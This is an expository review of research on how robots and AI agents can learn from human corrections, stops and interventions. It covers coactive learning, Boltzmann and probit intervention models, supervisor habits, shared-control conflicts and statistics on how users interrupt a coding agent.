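For example, a robot arm might carry a cup across a desk with a laptop on it. It starts with a weight of 0 on each time step spent above the laptop and −1 on each unit of path length, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. Its owner pushes it aside, which removes 4 time steps above the laptop and adds 1 unit of path length. The laptop weight becomes $0 + 0.1 \times (-4) = -0.4$, and the length weight becomes $-1 + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.9$.

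| Path | Steps above laptop | Length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 6 | 10 | −10.0 | −11.4 |
| After the push | 2 | 11 | −11.0 | −10.7 |

The robot now ranks the corrected path above its own, and it will apply the same weights to a second laptop further along. It has learned a trade-off in which it will travel up to 0.44 extra units, but no more, to avoid one step above the laptop. It also gives path length less weight than before, although the owner may have had no opinion about length.

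The derivation treats each push as independent of the others. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* drops that assumption and learns from the connections between successive pushes.

### Better, but not best

The update comes from coactive learning, in which a user answers each of a system's proposals with a slightly better one. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to robot arms at a grocery checkout. In a longer account, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), users could drag one point of a planned path, move the arm by hand, or pick a better path from a ranked list. The method assumes that the user has a hidden score for every path. Users never give a number, and a correction means only that the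 new path scores higher than the old one.

This is enough for a guarantee if corrections, on average, close at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the robot's path and the best path. If the robot's path scores 10, the best possible path scores 20 and the fraction is 0.2, corrected paths must average at least 12. The robot's average shortfall against the best path then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Corrections that fall short of the required improvement add a term equal to their average deficit divided by the fraction. A few slips have little effect on that average over many rounds, but a supervisor who habitually bends paths in a useless direction adds a deficit every time, which more data doesn't remove.

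Jain and colleagues also tested an algorithm that treats every corrected path as the best possible one. Across household and checkout tasks, it accumulated contradictory examples and ranked paths much worse than the coactive learner did. This is evidence against assuming that a correction shows the best action, at least for robot arms, where ordinary users find it hard to specify a whole motion.

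The word "preference" is broad in this literature. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a robot holding a knife should "strictly" keep it at a safe distance from people. This sounds like a safety limit, but it enters the score as a weighted feature, as does how far the robot contorts its arm. The falling mug is similar, since its owner pushes the robot to prevent damage and the robot records a trade-off.

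### What the pushing experiment tested

Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a robot arm that carried a cup at a tilt, too high above a table, or over a laptop. When the arm learned from the corrections, participants pushed for less time and with less total force than when a conventional controller returned it to its plan, and its motion came closer to the target. Participants rated how well the robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, and learning scored 5.10 and the conventional controller 1.70. They found the two about equally predictable.

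The researchers had no access to participants' private preferences, so they chose the objectives, showed participants the desired path and told them to obtain it with as little pushing as possible. The experiment therefore shows that people can convey a given objective by pushing, but not that preferences cause them to push spontaneously.

In most of Losey and colleagues' simulations, the simulated person guides the robot back whenever its distance from the desired path exceeds a set threshold, rather than weighing reward against effort. The robot learned well from these corrections, and about equally well in a check where the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model. A method's success at learning weights is therefore weak evidence that the corrections came from trading off reward against effort.

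### Predicting when a person will step in

*MILE* applies the trade-off to the timing of interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık write $Q(s,a)$ for the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat\pi$ for what the person expects the robot to do. If $a_h$ is the action the person would take, the probability of an intervention is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s, a_h) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c}{\sigma}\right),$$

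where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, $c$ the effort of intervening and $\sigma$ the amount of noise. Statisticians call this a probit rule. It uses the person's expectation of the robot because people usually have to decide before they see what the robot does next.

In the earlier example of the glass and plastic jars, suppose $c = 3$, $\sigma = 1$ and the person's own action would be worth 10 points. If the jar is glass, the person expects the robot's action to be worth 4, so the gap is 6 and the probability of an intervention is 99.9%. If the jar is plastic, the person expects the robot's action to be worth 8, so the gap is 2 and the probability is 16%.

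The robot cannot observe $Q$, but for a Boltzmann-rational person, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore write the rule in terms of the person's policy, which the robot is already trying to learn. They train one network for that policy and another for the person's expectations, using both the interventions and the moments when the person did nothing.

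In a study with ten participants, a robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. People intervened about 30–40% of the time. The rule based on expected improvement minus effort predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained only to classify them, and better than always predicting that nobody would step in. The rule is therefore a useful description of when people act, at least on this task.

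However, Korkmaz and Bıyık set the constant $c$ separately for each task rather than measuring anyone's effort. In simulation, they adjusted it to keep interventions below 30%. For the real arm, they used $c = 70$ and $\sigma = 100$, which gives a probability of intervening of about 24% even when the person's action would be no better than the robot's. The rule therefore allows for corrections caused by habits and slips as well as preferences. It also depends only on the present state, so it doesn't describe someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover, and it assumes that people predict the robot accurately.

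### Extending one correction into the future

People often correct a robot before it reaches the states they are worried about, which leaves the learner without examples from those states. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predictions. Their system predicts a simulated car's path over the next ten steps (one second) if it keeps repeating its proposed action. It draws this path on the screen, and the person takes over if the path ends badly.

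If the car was going to hold its course towards a barrier and the driver steered left, the system records that steering left is better than holding course, both now and in each of the next few predicted states. Training then raises the probability of the driver's action relative to the car's in each of these states, and also trains the system to imitate how the person actually drove.

The number of predicted states matters because the person never said what they would do in them. With too few, the learner trains on little of the dangerous region, and with too many, it applies a gentle left turn to states where only hard braking would help. Success in the driving task peaked at four predicted states, or 0.4 seconds. With a real person supervising, the trained car completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps of training, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods. All the experiments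 were in simulation, and the method assumes the person knows the best correction.

"Preference" has a narrower meaning here than in the stairwell example. It means only that one action is ranked above another, not that a gain elsewhere could reverse the ranking. The people in the driving task were supposed to intervene when they foresaw a failure such as a crash or leaving the road. When Cai and colleagues replaced them with a trained driving program, it took over if the predicted path contained a safety violation or if the car was too slow. The training data doesn't distinguish between the pairs these two conditions produce, although driving too slowly disappoints people rather than endangering them.

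### One driver's overrides

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed, or at a safe gap behind a slower vehicle. Pressing the accelerator overrides it until the driver lets go. *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) used these presses to learn how one driver likes to accelerate when overtaking.

The driver, an experienced commuter, made three round trips on a French motorway. On one, the cruise control handled all acceleration and the driver was not allowed to override it. On another, the driver had full manual control. On the last, the cruise control was active and the driver could override it whenever it failed to meet their expectations. Of 223 overtakes, Xu and colleagues kept 140 for training, 88 of them manual and 52 of them overrides. They grouped the acceleration curves into three types.

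| Acceleration | Manual | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 19 | 29 |
| Moderate | 8 | 20 |
| Almost none | 61 | 3 |

Overrides happened mostly when the car was close behind a slower vehicle and far below its target speed. A classifier using only the situation before the overtake picked the right type of curve 89% of the time on held-out data. A second model then adjusted the standard curve, and its predictions for overrides had an average correlation of 0.80 with what the driver did.

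A safety limit fairly clearly doesn't explain these corrections. The driver pressed the accelerator near another vehicle because the automation was too timid, and pressed harder in some situations than in others. A safety motive may have played some part, since brisk acceleration can make an overtake safer, but the driver had been told to act on personal expectations.

Data from one driver can show that such overrides exist and that the situation predicts them, but it is harder to tell how much of the pattern is specific to that driver. Anyone stuck behind a slow lorry has to speed up to pass it, unlike someone who approaches with speed to spare, so part of the classifier's success reflects the manoeuvre rather than the person. Separating the two would require more drivers, as would estimating what share of all takeovers come from preference. Xu and colleagues also excluded from the training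 data every overtake in which the driver accepted the cruise control's behaviour, so their model can learn what drivers do when dissatisfied but has little information about how much more caution than they would like they will tolerate.

### Does every correction reveal a reward?

Jeon and colleagues make the general case for reading corrections as evidence about reward. They include the emergency stop, which seems to say very little. Their argument needs four premises:

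1. The person corrected the robot on purpose.
2. The system knows what else the person could have done.
3. Each of those options leads to a robot motion that the system can work out.
4. The person tends to choose the option whose motion has the higher reward.

Someone watching the robot at the stairwell can press the stop button, which makes the robot stand still for the rest of the episode, or let it carry on as planned. If the person presses the button, standing still probably has the higher reward, and the system can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, as it would after any other choice.

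The premise that corrections are purposeful fails when a supervisor presses the wrong button by accident. The Boltzmann model allows for errors, but only if worse errors are less likely, and accidental button presses needn't follow that pattern.

It can be hard to know which options the supervisor had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference. If the supervisor had only a stop button, a stop means that they wanted the robot to stand still rather than carry on. If they could also have steered it into the corridor, the same stop suggests that they preferred standing still to the detour too. A system that wrongly assumes the supervisor could steer will infer that they would rather have the robot wait beside the stairwell than take the corridor.

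A person may have a good reason to correct a robot without revealing anything new about reward. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that if a person had to intervene, the robot's objective "was not quite right". *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability* (Hagenow, Senft and colleagues, 2021) describes work where this inference fails. A robot presses layers of composite material onto an aircraft part, and a technician adjusts its force or position when a bubble appears. The robot's objective already matches the technician's, which is a flat surface, and its general plan is sound. The correction provides information about this particular part. If the robot's features don't include bubbles, it may infer that people prefer it to press harder.

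The most serious objection for safety limits grants all four premises. If the person is perfectly reliable, a stop tells the system only that

$$r(\text{stand still}) \ge r(\text{carry on}),$$

which is how Jeon and colleagues write it when $\beta$ goes to infinity. An intervention that takes effort shows that the gap is bigger than the effort, but not by how much. The simulated experts of Luo and colleagues behave this way in one set of tests, usually stepping in when the value of their own action exceeds that of the robot's by a set margin. Silence gives a bound on the other side. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023), a teacher tolerates a student's action unless the teacher could do better by more than a fixed amount, so an uncorrected action may still be somewhat worse than the teacher's.

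Suppose the robot would gain 6 points by passing the stairwell and the supervisor stops it. The supervisor's objection to passing then outweighs a gain of 6 points. If the supervisor also stops the robot when the gain is 600, the objection outweighs 600 points. A safety limit would explain every such stop, but so would a strong enough preference. If an attentive supervisor then lets the robot pass for a gain of 1,000, the objection can be outweighed, so there was no absolute limit at that spot.

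Defenders of the reward reading can infer how much people care from how inconsistently they stop the robot, but only when the stakes are moderate. Someone who stops it 73% of the time cares less than someone who stops it 95% of the time. Even then, the rewards can be estimated only up to a scale, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With $\beta = 1$, a person for whom stopping is better by 5 points fails to stop the robot about once in 150 occasions, and a person for whom it is better by 10 points fails about once in 22,000. Nobody will watch a robot approach a stairwell 22,000 times, so the largest losses are the hardest to estimate from the data.

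Jeon and colleagues suggest that some things should not be left to inference. They note that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand, and that in safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars, designers may need to impose constraints before the system starts learning from users.

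## Habits and expectations of the supervisor

A supervisor may correct a robot for reasons that have little to do with the task. One who stops every robot at the stairwell corner out of habit would do so even if the stairs were boarded over. Corrections can also depend on the supervisor's expectations, meaning beliefs about how well a particular robot will perform, usually based on its record. For example, a supervisor who has heard from colleagues that a new robot never makes mistakes might stop it as soon as it drifts slightly towards the stairs, even though they had let a clumsier robot drift just as far that morning.

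Someone with a stable preference about outcomes would treat the two robots alike unless their drifting was likely to end differently. But a robot's record is evidence about what it will do next, and anyone trying to prevent failures should use it. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model allows for this, but it keeps the constant $c$ fixed for each task. If people demand more of some robots than of others, the shortfall that prompts a correction varies from robot to robot. If they correct out of habit, they may step in when the robot isn't falling short.

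### Personal styles of correcting

Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, measured one kind of habit directly. They showed 34 people twelve recorded drives of a simulated car that was supposed to reach a large orange ball. As the participants watched, they turned a steering wheel that didn't control the car to show how it should have steered. A path planner supplied the correct steering angle at each moment. Some people consistently turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some turned it early and others late.

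Their method, MIND MELD, represents each person's style as a short list of numbers, $w$. A neural network takes $w$ and a stretch of the person's steering and predicts

$$d_t = a_t - o_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the angle the person chose and $o_t$ is the right one. Subtracting the predicted difference from the person's angle gives a better training example. If someone always turns the wheel half as far again as necessary, the network should learn to turn their 15 degrees into 10. On a drive that the network had not seen in training, the method improved people's corrections by 63%.

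The learned numbers correlated strongly with how far people over- or under-corrected (−0.69) and how early or late they did so (0.70). They had no significant correlation with personality, driving experience or trust in automation. This is good evidence that people's correcting styles persist from one drive to the next. But the experiment didn't vary the stakes, so it cannot show whether someone who usually steers late would also steer late to avoid a pedestrian.

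MIND MELD also assumes there is one best route. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that some people might prefer a scenic route to a fast one. The method would treat a deliberate turn towards the scenic route as a bad steering habit and remove it from the training data.

### Expecting more of a competent robot

Wang and colleagues tested whether a robot's record changes how people correct it. Each of their 60 participants supervised a robot arm through 64 trials, in which it had to pick up a coloured shape and put it into the hole of the same colour. Half the participants supervised a competent robot, programmed to succeed in 75% of trials if left alone, and the other half supervised an incompetent one, programmed to succeed in 25%. Both robots failed by heading for a hole of the wrong colour or for a spot near the right hole. Participants could push the arm whenever they wanted.

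The arm also moved in one of three styles, with ten participants for each combination of style and record. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going. Illegible motion first headed towards holes that were not the arm's destination. The robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received the maximum payment, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.

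Wang and colleagues found the opposite of what they had expected. They had predicted that people would trust the competent robot, and so correct it late and miss some of its failures. They had also predicted that people would distrust the incompetent robot, and so correct it when it was about to succeed.

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary corrections (share of planned successes) | 9.8% | 2.0% |
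| Missed corrections (share of planned failures) | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 16% | 4% |
| Path remaining at correction, predictable motion | 14% | 5% |

Over 64 trials, these rates amount to about five unnecessary corrections and less than one missed failure per participant for the competent robot. For the incompetent robot, they amount to about five missed failures and almost no unnecessary corrections. The rate of unnecessary corrections had a mean of 9.8% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a minority of participants probably made most of them. The style of motion had no significant effect on either kind of error.

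A supervisor with a fixed threshold for stepping in would have behaved as Wang and colleagues predicted. Suppose the supervisor steps in whenever failure seems more likely than success, and the arm's movement so far is equally consistent with both. The chance of failure then depends only on the robot's record. It is 75% for the incompetent robot and 25% for the competent one, so the supervisor should stop only the incompetent one. The participants tended to do the opposite. Unless they had badly misjudged the robots' records, they were applying different thresholds to the two robots.

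Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately. Fatigue might also explain the missed corrections, because supervisors of the incompetent robot had three times as many failures to fix. However, participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what growing fatigue would produce. The pattern also held after the first 32 trials, when people had had time to get to know their robot. In the later trials, the rate of unnecessary corrections was 9.1% for the competent robot and 2.1% for the incompetent one, and the rate of missed corrections was 0.8% and 8.2%, respectively.

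The evidence on timing is weaker. The statistical tests treat about 1,950 corrections as independent, although they came from only 60 people. More of the competent robot's corrections also came while the arm was heading for the right hole. If people make those corrections earlier, the average would shift even if everyone responded to real errors at the same point.

If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, supervisors start to correct smaller faults as a robot becomes more competent. This is a problem for any method that learns a fixed threshold for corrections, because a threshold fitted to the robot's clumsy early behaviour would make these smaller faults look as serious as the old ones. Higher expectations could also distort an estimate of a safety limit. As the robot's control improves, the supervisor should let it get closer to the edge of the stairwell before intervening, but higher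 expectations might lead them to intervene further away. However, the experiment used a harmless error, putting a shape in the wrong hole, so it does not show whether people are also stricter with competent robots near a real danger.

The study only weakly supports the assumption that people trade precision against effort. People who pushed harder tended to leave the arm closer to the right position, but the correlation was never higher than 0.18, and it was 0.01 for the incompetent robot with legible motion. The force of a correction is therefore a poor guide to how precisely it shows what the person wanted.

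### Adapting to assistance

In shared control, people also form expectations about the assistance. A system that helps someone reach a goal usually has to infer the goal from their input, typically on the assumption that they steer as they would without help. Aronson and Short (2024) tested this assumption with a computer game and a robot arm in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*.

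In the game, 24 people used arrow keys to move a fast, spiked ball and pop drifting bubbles. The ball's velocity was

$$v = \gamma u + (1-\gamma)a,$$

where $u$ was the player's command and $a$ was the program's. Everyone played with $\gamma$ set to 1, 0.5 and 0. At 0 the program moved the ball by itself, and the keys affected only its guess about which bubble the player wanted. More assistance led to more popped bubbles, but it also changed how people played. Without help, 16 of the 24 described specific tactics, such as moving along diagonals. With equal blending, 11 aimed for clusters of bubbles, and some explained that they left the fine movements to the program. When the program had full control, 10 pressed keys more or less at random. The recorded key presses also changed direction less as the assistance increased. A learner that treated the random presses as choices would find intentions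 where there were none.

In the second experiment, held in a public walkway, thirty people steered an arm towards one of two cups of sweets while the "assistance" pulled it towards points with no cup. When the person's input and the assistance counted equally, participants picked up a cup in 42 of 120 attempts. They then had four more attempts at a difficulty that depended on how well they had done, and everyone succeeded at least once over the two sets.

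To succeed, participants had to steer against the controller's pull. If the controller commands 3 centimetres per second to the left and both inputs count equally, a person who wants the arm to stay still must command 3 centimetres per second to the right. A system that ignores its own pull would infer that the person wants something on the right, but the person's goal hasn't changed and they are only countering the controller's mistake about it. Some participants also moved the arm just to find out how it responded, not to reach a goal.

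These were short, simple tasks, and people may not adapt so readily to more complicated systems. The improvement with practice was also small, with participants averaging 0.3 more successes in the later attempts of the two sets than in the earlier ones. Even so, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that the same input means the same thing at every level of assistance.

People might also steer because they want to feel in control. Psychologists call the feeling that one's own actions are causing events the sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm towards objects with a joystick, and varied the robot's share of control from 0 to 1. As the robot's share rose, the arm took a shorter path, but people felt less in control of it. Across the trials, people tended to feel a stronger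 sense of agency when the path was longer (a correlation of 0.52).

Participants could then set the robot's share of control with a dial that started at one half. If losing agency drove people to take control back, many should have turned the dial down. The average setting stayed at or near one half in 54% of the 192 trials and was near full automation in 20%. People chose full manual control in only 5%. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced people and that using the dial while steering took too much effort. The study shows that automation can reduce the sense of agency, but it gives little evidence that people correct a robot to restore it.

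They also cite earlier research in which people did value control above convenience. Over three weeks, participants with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with operating a robot arm manually than with full automation, even though automation took less effort.

Assistance doesn't always reduce the sense of control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people whose assistance adapted to their detected emotional state rated their overall control at 7.4, compared with 6.5 and 5.8 in the other two groups. Assistance may also work better when people can tell what the robot is trying to do. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) found that assistance that communicated the robot's intentions reduced disagreement between person and robot. Ordinary shared control did not noticeably reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and in one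 scenario it made disagreement worse.

### When person and controller push against each other

In haptic shared control, a controller guides a person through forces they can feel in a steering wheel or joystick. This makes disagreement easy to measure, because a conflict occurs whenever the person and the controller push in opposite directions. For a steering wheel, that means $T_D T_C < 0$, where $T_D$ is the driver's torque and $T_C$ is the controller's.

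A driver and a controller can conflict when there is no danger, simply because the driver usually takes a different line through a bend. In *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) had sixteen people drive round bends in a simulator at a fixed speed of 24 metres per second. One controller steered by the centre of the road, and the other followed a model of the drivers' own average path. With the second controller, conflicts were less frequent by a factor of 2.3, and drivers' torque was lower by a factor of 3.2. A system that treated every opposing torque as a response to danger would have misread many of these differences in habit.

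The human-like path probably wasn't the only reason for the improvement. The second controller also applied some torque in anticipation of each bend, whereas the first only corrected errors. There were also fewer conflicts in left-hand bends, even though the modelled path matched the drivers' average less closely there. Scholtens and colleagues point out that this path happened to lean in the direction drivers cut the corner. Supporting the driver's initial intention may therefore matter more than reproducing the exact line. Despite the large drop in conflicts, drivers did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying.

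Two other studies tried to fit the guidance to each person. In *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014) adjusted a steering controller to individual drivers. It matched their steering angles better, but differences in timing and position remained, and the torques did not fall meaningfully. In *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*, de Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016) gave twelve operators a repetitive movement task and based the guidance on how each had moved without help. This reduced but did not eliminate conflicts, because people changed their preferred path once they felt the guidance. Updating the guidance after every trial worked better. A person's customary path is therefore partly a response to the controller, and a recording of how they move without help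 may not show how they will want to move with it.

The stiffness of the guidance matters too. Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, asked twelve people to follow a moving target for a minute at a time with a pen-like device that pulled their hand towards it. They measured conflict as

$$E = \int_0^T \max(0, -F \cdot v)\,dt,$$

where $F$ is the guiding force, $v$ is the velocity of the hand and $T$ is the length of the trial. The integral grows only while the guidance pushes against the person's movement. Moderately soft guidance kept people about as accurate as a standard stiff controller, with much less conflict, a lower workload and a stronger sense of agency. Some of the reduction is purely mechanical, since a weak force cannot oppose anyone very strongly. But that is also a reason to be careful with force as a measure of motive. The people and the target were the same in both cases, yet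 a system that took the size of the conflict as a measure of how much they cared would conclude that they cared less when the guidance was soft.

Real danger can produce the same signal. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator. On every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcycle and would hit it unless the driver steered away. The more the driver's torque conflicted with the car's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers complained of mismatched intentions, a wheel that resisted them and a lack of safety. The conflict measure therefore combines crash avoidance with disagreements over how to overtake, and drivers also differ in how they like to steer.

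### Interrupting software agents

Supervisors' habits can change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, users approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can let it act without approval and interrupt it if necessary. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

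Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. A lack of interruptions can therefore mean that a beginner has checked the action or that an experienced user has not yet seen a reason to object. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would require more interruptions even if their habits hadn't changed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

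Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The last three categories make up 19% of interruptions, and in these the agent may have done nothing wrong. A learner that penalized the agent for each of them would penalize it for having helped enough, or for following instructions that the user later changed. None of the listed categories is specifically about preventing harm, although the list is incomplete and some corrections in the largest category may have prevented harm.

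## Stalled progress, slips and delays

Suppose the delivery robot halts three metres from the open stairwell because someone has left a trolley in the corridor. The robot is in no danger, and the supervisor doesn't mind the route. The supervisor waits for ten seconds to see whether the robot will find a way round. After thirty seconds they take over, steer it past the trolley and hand it back.

This takeover is a rescue, and it doesn't fit any of the four causes considered so far. The robot was nowhere near a safety limit, and the supervisor didn't act out of habit or by accident. The takeover doesn't show a new preference either, because the robot's objective already includes finishing deliveries. The robot lacks the skill to get past a trolley, so a learning system that responded by changing its reward weights would be changing the wrong thing.

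A rescue also depends on history. The robot had the same position and speed at ten seconds as at thirty, so a rule that uses only the present state can't explain why the supervisor acted at one moment and not the other.

### Progress and the timing of interventions

The most detailed evidence for rescue comes from the data behind Q-OIL. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people, all familiar with teleoperation, supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

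To judge these steps afterwards, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task. Its value function $V^*(s)$ estimates how promising state $s$ is, and $Q^*(s,a)$ estimates how promising it is to take action $a$ there. The only reward was for success, so $V^*$ is roughly $0.99^n$, where $n$ is the number of steps the reference policy would still need to succeed.

If people were reacting to bad actions, the robot's action should have compared worse with the best available one at the moments when they stepped in. It hardly did. The ratio of the two actions' values was nearly the same in intervention states as in other states. The change in $V^*$ over the preceding steps separated them better, because takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a drop. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose an intervention rule based on progress, which they measure as the gain in value over the last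 $k$ steps:

$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

The person is more likely to intervene when $\Delta_t$ falls below a threshold $\delta$. In the fitted rule, $k$ is 9 steps and $\delta$ is −0.158. The person intervenes with probability 0.599 when $\Delta_t$ is below the threshold and 0.377 otherwise.

Because its threshold is negative, the fitted rule describes setbacks better than stalled progress. A robot that stands still has a change in value of zero, which is above the threshold of −0.158, so the rule gives it the lower probability. The rule gives the higher probability only when the value falls past that threshold. A fall from 0.60 to 0.44, for instance, means going from about 51 steps away from success to about 82, as might happen if the arm dropped the object.

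The researchers also tested how well three rules predicted interventions in data they had held back. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Quality of the present action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

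Progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its alarms were false. Action quality also predicted interventions better than chance, so bad actions are relevant too. The progress rule did much better as a stand-in for people when comparing learning methods. It ranked six methods in the same order as tests with four human supervisors did. This makes it useful for simulation, but a correct ranking doesn't show why any particular person stepped in.

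The participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their introduction to the procedure gave them that criterion, the importance of progress partly reflects their instructions.

People supervising a very different robot gave similar reasons for intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people a tracked robot exploring simulated tunnels. In each of four scenarios, participants could help it once by placing a waypoint on the map. They mentioned the robot stalling, getting stuck near walls and taking inefficient routes. One participant deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time.

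Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot longer to recover, though only five participants were experienced. The novices' help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone, and in one scenario the robot did better without help. A rescue can therefore be unnecessary. The researchers designed the failures around lost progress and told everyone to help the robot explore efficiently, so the experiment shows how people time a rescue but not how often rescue is the reason for a correction.

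People also help robots outside such experiments. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) observed reactions to a drink-making robot in everyday use. People responded to repeated errors by physically helping the robot in 69% of interactions.

### Corrections as hints

People who correct a robot don't always choose a better action than the robot did. In the Q-OIL data, the human's action had a higher $Q^*$ than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, compared with 50% by chance.

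Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the number of steps to the goal after each action with the number after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. If the best action would have led to success in 20 steps, the average intervention action would have led to it in about 63. In 30% of intervention segments, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

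Clumsiness probably explains only part of this. The tasks allow more than one solution, and $Q^*$ reflects the one that the reference policy found. If that policy grasps an object from the right and the person approaches from the left, the person's first movements look like a loss of progress under $Q^*$, even if they lead to a good grasp. The robot's own policy also diverged from people's corrections as it learned. In the states where people had corrected it, the final policy preferred different actions, with $Q^*$ values at least as high as those of the corrections.

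This is why Q-OIL uses corrections only as hints for exploration, through the bonus described earlier. It keeps two estimates of long-run value, called critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward $r$. The optimistic critic aims for

$$r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{person in control}] + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

where $b$ is the bonus, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is a discount on the future, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The robot favours actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, so at first it tends to try what the person tried. A weak imitation term pushes it the same way.

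The last term uses the task critic, which keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. If a single critic handled everything, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the bonus of 0.025 used in simulation, a ten-step takeover would add about 0.24 to the value of the mistake just before it, in a task where success is worth 1. In simulations with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus grew.

On two real tasks for a pair of robot arms, the method did better than one that combined imitation of corrections with ordinary reinforcement learning. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with none for the other method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of ten attempts, compared with 30%. The tests are small, but they support treating a rescue as fallible advice.

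### Seven features of a robot's motion

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, also looked for what prompts corrections, but started from the robot's movements. They used data from the experiment with competent and incompetent robot arms that Wang and colleagues described in 2025. The 2025 paper reported 60 participants, but the new analysis covers 120, with 7,435 trials and 3,585 corrections.

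The researchers described each planned path by seven features, measured at every moment, and trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would correct the robot. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the optimality score alone, which represents the usual Boltzmann account that corrections become more likely as the path becomes less efficient. They then removed one feature at a time, and repeated the analysis with corrections made in the first 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the path.

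| Feature | What it measures | Effect of removing it on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected velocity | Whether the arm moves in the direction of a smooth path to the goal | Worse at 80% |
| Expected position | Distance from where a smooth path would put the arm next | None reported |
| Directness | Whether the arm is heading straight for the goal | Worse at 80% and 90% |
| Consistency | Whether the arm keeps its direction from one moment to the next | Worse at 100% |
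| Legibility | How early the motion reveals its goal | None reported |
| Distance to goal | How far away the goal is now | Better at 70%, 80% and 90% |
| Optimality | Whether the latest movement made the total path longer | Worse at 80%, 90% and 100% |

The network with all seven features predicted corrections better than the one with only the optimality score, especially when the data included late corrections. No single feature was decisive. Removing the optimality score made predictions worse, but the score does not fully explain why people step in.

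Wang and colleagues conclude that people respond to the history of the motion as well as its present state. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't test it, because both networks received the whole sequence. A test would need a network that received only the present state. They also split the data by trajectory, so the same people probably appear in both the training and test data, which makes the predictions look better than they might be for a new supervisor.

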